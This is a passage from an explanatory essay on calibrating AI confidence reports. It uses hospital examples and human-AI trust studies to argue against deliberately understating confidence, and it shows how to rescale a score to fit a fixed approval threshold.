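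This learning depends on the AI's confidence varying between answers. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, and its confidence was the only clue to which answers were right. If it had reported the same confidence for every answer, nobody could have learned to do better than chance. A shifted or compressed scale is therefore much less harmful to an experienced user than a cap so low that most answers get the same number.

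Most users don't get immediate feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a set of four experiments, found that without such feedback, an AI that had been wrong in every previous conversation was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A doctor may not learn for months, or ever, whether a diagnosis was correct. In such settings the builder has to correct the AI's stated confidence, because users lack the feedback to do it themselves.

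### Should a system understate its confidence on purpose?

When an overconfident error would do far more harm than a needless check, some people favor having the system report less confidence than it has. They argue that avoiding a disaster is worth a little lost efficiency, and that users look at the confidence number long before they read any guidance about thresholds.

The main reply is that the threshold already accounts for how bad each error is, so shrinking a calibrated system's confidence as a precaution counts the same danger twice. In the hospital example, the threshold is 99% because an unsafe order is 99 times as bad as a needless check. Suppose the builder halves the system's log-odds. An order then needs a 99.99% chance of being safe to be approved without a check, which would make sense only if an unsafe order were 9,801 times as bad as a needless check. Among 10,000 orders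 that are each 99.9% safe, the pharmacist would make 9,990 needless checks to catch 10 unsafe orders. Those checks would together be about ten times as bad as letting the unsafe orders through.

People who weigh errors differently also use the same estimate. Van Calster and Vickers contrast a patient who wants to be very sure of not having cancer before giving up further tests with one who strongly dislikes treatment. Underestimating cancer risk harms the first patient and overestimating it harms the second, so no single distortion protects both. With an accurate estimate, each patient can apply their own threshold.

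Lower confidence is also not always the cautious choice. If a system is 95% sure that a patient has internal bleeding, and the hospital operates only when confidence is at least 90%, lowering the number to 85% delays the operation.

Apparently deliberate understatement is often doubt about the system, and that doubt belongs in the probability. Suppose the system says 99.5%, but the hospital suspects the true figure is 92%. If the hospital gives that suspicion more than a 1 in 15 chance of being right, the weighted average falls below 99% and the order should go to the pharmacist. When errors are this harmful, even a small doubt can change the decision, just as a moderate suspicion of overconfidence can be enough for a cap to improve the expected log score. The weighted average is the hospital's honest estimate, so the hospital doesn't need to lower it again.

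Experiments on human behaviour don't support understating confidence either. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people made better final judgments when the advice they saw was overconfident. In the data used to design the confidence adjustment, the advice was right about 80% of the time, while people were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing it and 74% to 77% afterward. They would have done better by always following the advice, so pushing them toward it helped. The researchers accept that overstating confidence can mislead users and say their methods aren't suitable for practical use.

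That result shows that whether it helps to overstate or understate confidence depends on whether people trust the system too little or too much. It doesn't justify overstatement in a hospital, where an expert may be better than the system and should often overrule it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that people failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and let wrong advice change a correct answer in 1.7% of cases. For teams like these, lowering the stated confidence could easily increase the more common mistake, failing to adopt correct advice.

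Understatement is also hard to sustain when users get quick feedback, because they will learn to adjust the numbers upward, as the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment did. Without that feedback, users may keep rejecting good advice indefinitely.

Lowering the reported confidence to account for the consequences of errors is still reasonable when nobody can change the threshold. Suppose a hospital's software approves any order above 90%, and the vendor won't alter that setting. The hospital has weighed the harm of wrong approvals against the burden of extra reviews and needs a 99% threshold. The builder can divide the odds by 11 before passing the probability to the software. A true 99% becomes 90%, 99.9% becomes 98.9%, and 95% becomes 63%. The software then approves the same orders it would have approved with the original probabilities and a 99% threshold. This is Platt scaling with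 a slope of 1 and a negative constant, chosen to match the threshold the hospital needs instead of fitted to the system's past results. It works much better than a cap below 90%, which would send every order to the pharmacist.

The same reasoning can apply to a warning light or an alarm that goes off at a fixed level, or to users who are known to act at the wrong point and can't be retrained. With such users, the builder should test the change first because they may not respond as expected. The adjusted number is a control signal and no longer a probability, so the builder should label it as a score and keep the original for anyone who needs to estimate a risk, add up expected cases or check the system's calibration.
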